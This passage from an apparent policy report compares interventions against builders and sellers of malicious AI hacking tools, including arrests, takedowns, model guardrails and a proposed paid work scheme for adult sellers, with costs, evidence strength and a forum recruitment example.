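The evidence column describes how well researchers have measured each intervention, including on other kinds of cybercrime. No intervention has good evidence on builders of malicious AI tools. "Unpublished" means we found no figure.

| Intervention | Whom it reaches | Evidence | Likely effect on builders | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police visits and workshops | Mostly under-18s who have hacked or might | Weak, with no proper comparison group | Small and years away | Unpublished | Harmless teenagers come to police attention |
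| One-day events | Skilled volunteers, mostly teenagers | Very weak, mainly satisfaction surveys | Very small | Unpublished; companies pay their own costs | Rule-breakers meet each other |
| Company placements | First-time offenders aged 12 to 23 | Weak, with 14 cases and no reoffending results | Small, but useful for a skilled participant | Unpublished | The company has nothing for them to do |
| Search advertisements | Mostly buyers | Moderate but mixed | Close to none | A few thousand pounds for six months | They confuse hobbyists |
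| Arrests | Sellers whom police can identify and reach | Moderate for attack-for-hire services | One seller at a time | Unpublished, probably high | Publicity, leaked code or revenge |
| Takedowns | Sellers with servers or websites to seize | Fairly good for attack-for-hire services | Lasts weeks | Unpublished | Sellers return better prepared |
| Guardrails | Everyone using a company's model | Moderate, from forum posts and company tests | Raises the cost of building | Unpublished; AI companies pay | Builders move to open-weight models |
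| Paid track for adults | Sellers who need the income | None | Possibly the largest per person reached | Perhaps €12,000 each in wages | It rewards crime |

The best evidence is for interventions whose effects researchers could measure from attack data, and those effects mostly faded within weeks. The effects of diversion should last longer, but that makes them harder to measure. Guardrails will probably be the most effective intervention for the next year or so, since they affect every builder who relies on a commercial model and forum users complain about them so much. Their advantage shrinks as open-weight models improve.

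### A paid track for adults

The paid track doesn't exist yet, though the National Crime Agency has suggested something similar for offenders who want money.

Suppose a scheme paid each of the 50 sellers in the example at the start of this section €2,000 a month for six months of supervised work. The total would be €600,000, not counting mentors' pay. If the scheme removed 2.5 builders, it would cost €240,000 per builder. If the replacement rate were 90 per cent, it would remove half a builder, which works out at €1.2 million per builder. Most malicious AI tools do too little damage to justify that cost. The scheme would make more sense if it took only the few sellers whose tools work and whose customers would struggle to find a substitute.

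Staff would have to test each seller's tool before admitting him, because many vendors have no product and some people would pretend to have one to collect six months' wages. Once admitted, the participant would hand over his server, code and forum account. To discourage people from starting a chatbot in order to qualify, the scheme could accept only sellers who had been active before it opened. After a few years, nearly everyone in the trade would have started too late to join, and the organisers would have to close the scheme or move the date, which would weaken the deterrent.

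Timing matters too. The Norwegian study of offenders suggests that a wage may have more effect on a seller who is already thinking of leaving than on one whose business is going well. Besides the weeks after a takedown, a good time to make an offer is when a skilled person first turns up on a forum looking for work. In March 2025, somebody on Dread advertised his ability to build AI models, said he had five years' experience, and offered to make a hacking assistant for anyone who wanted one. Another member replied that he might recruit him for his team. Outreach workers could answer posts like this by offering paid legal work, as long as they had an employer willing to hire someone found on such a forum.
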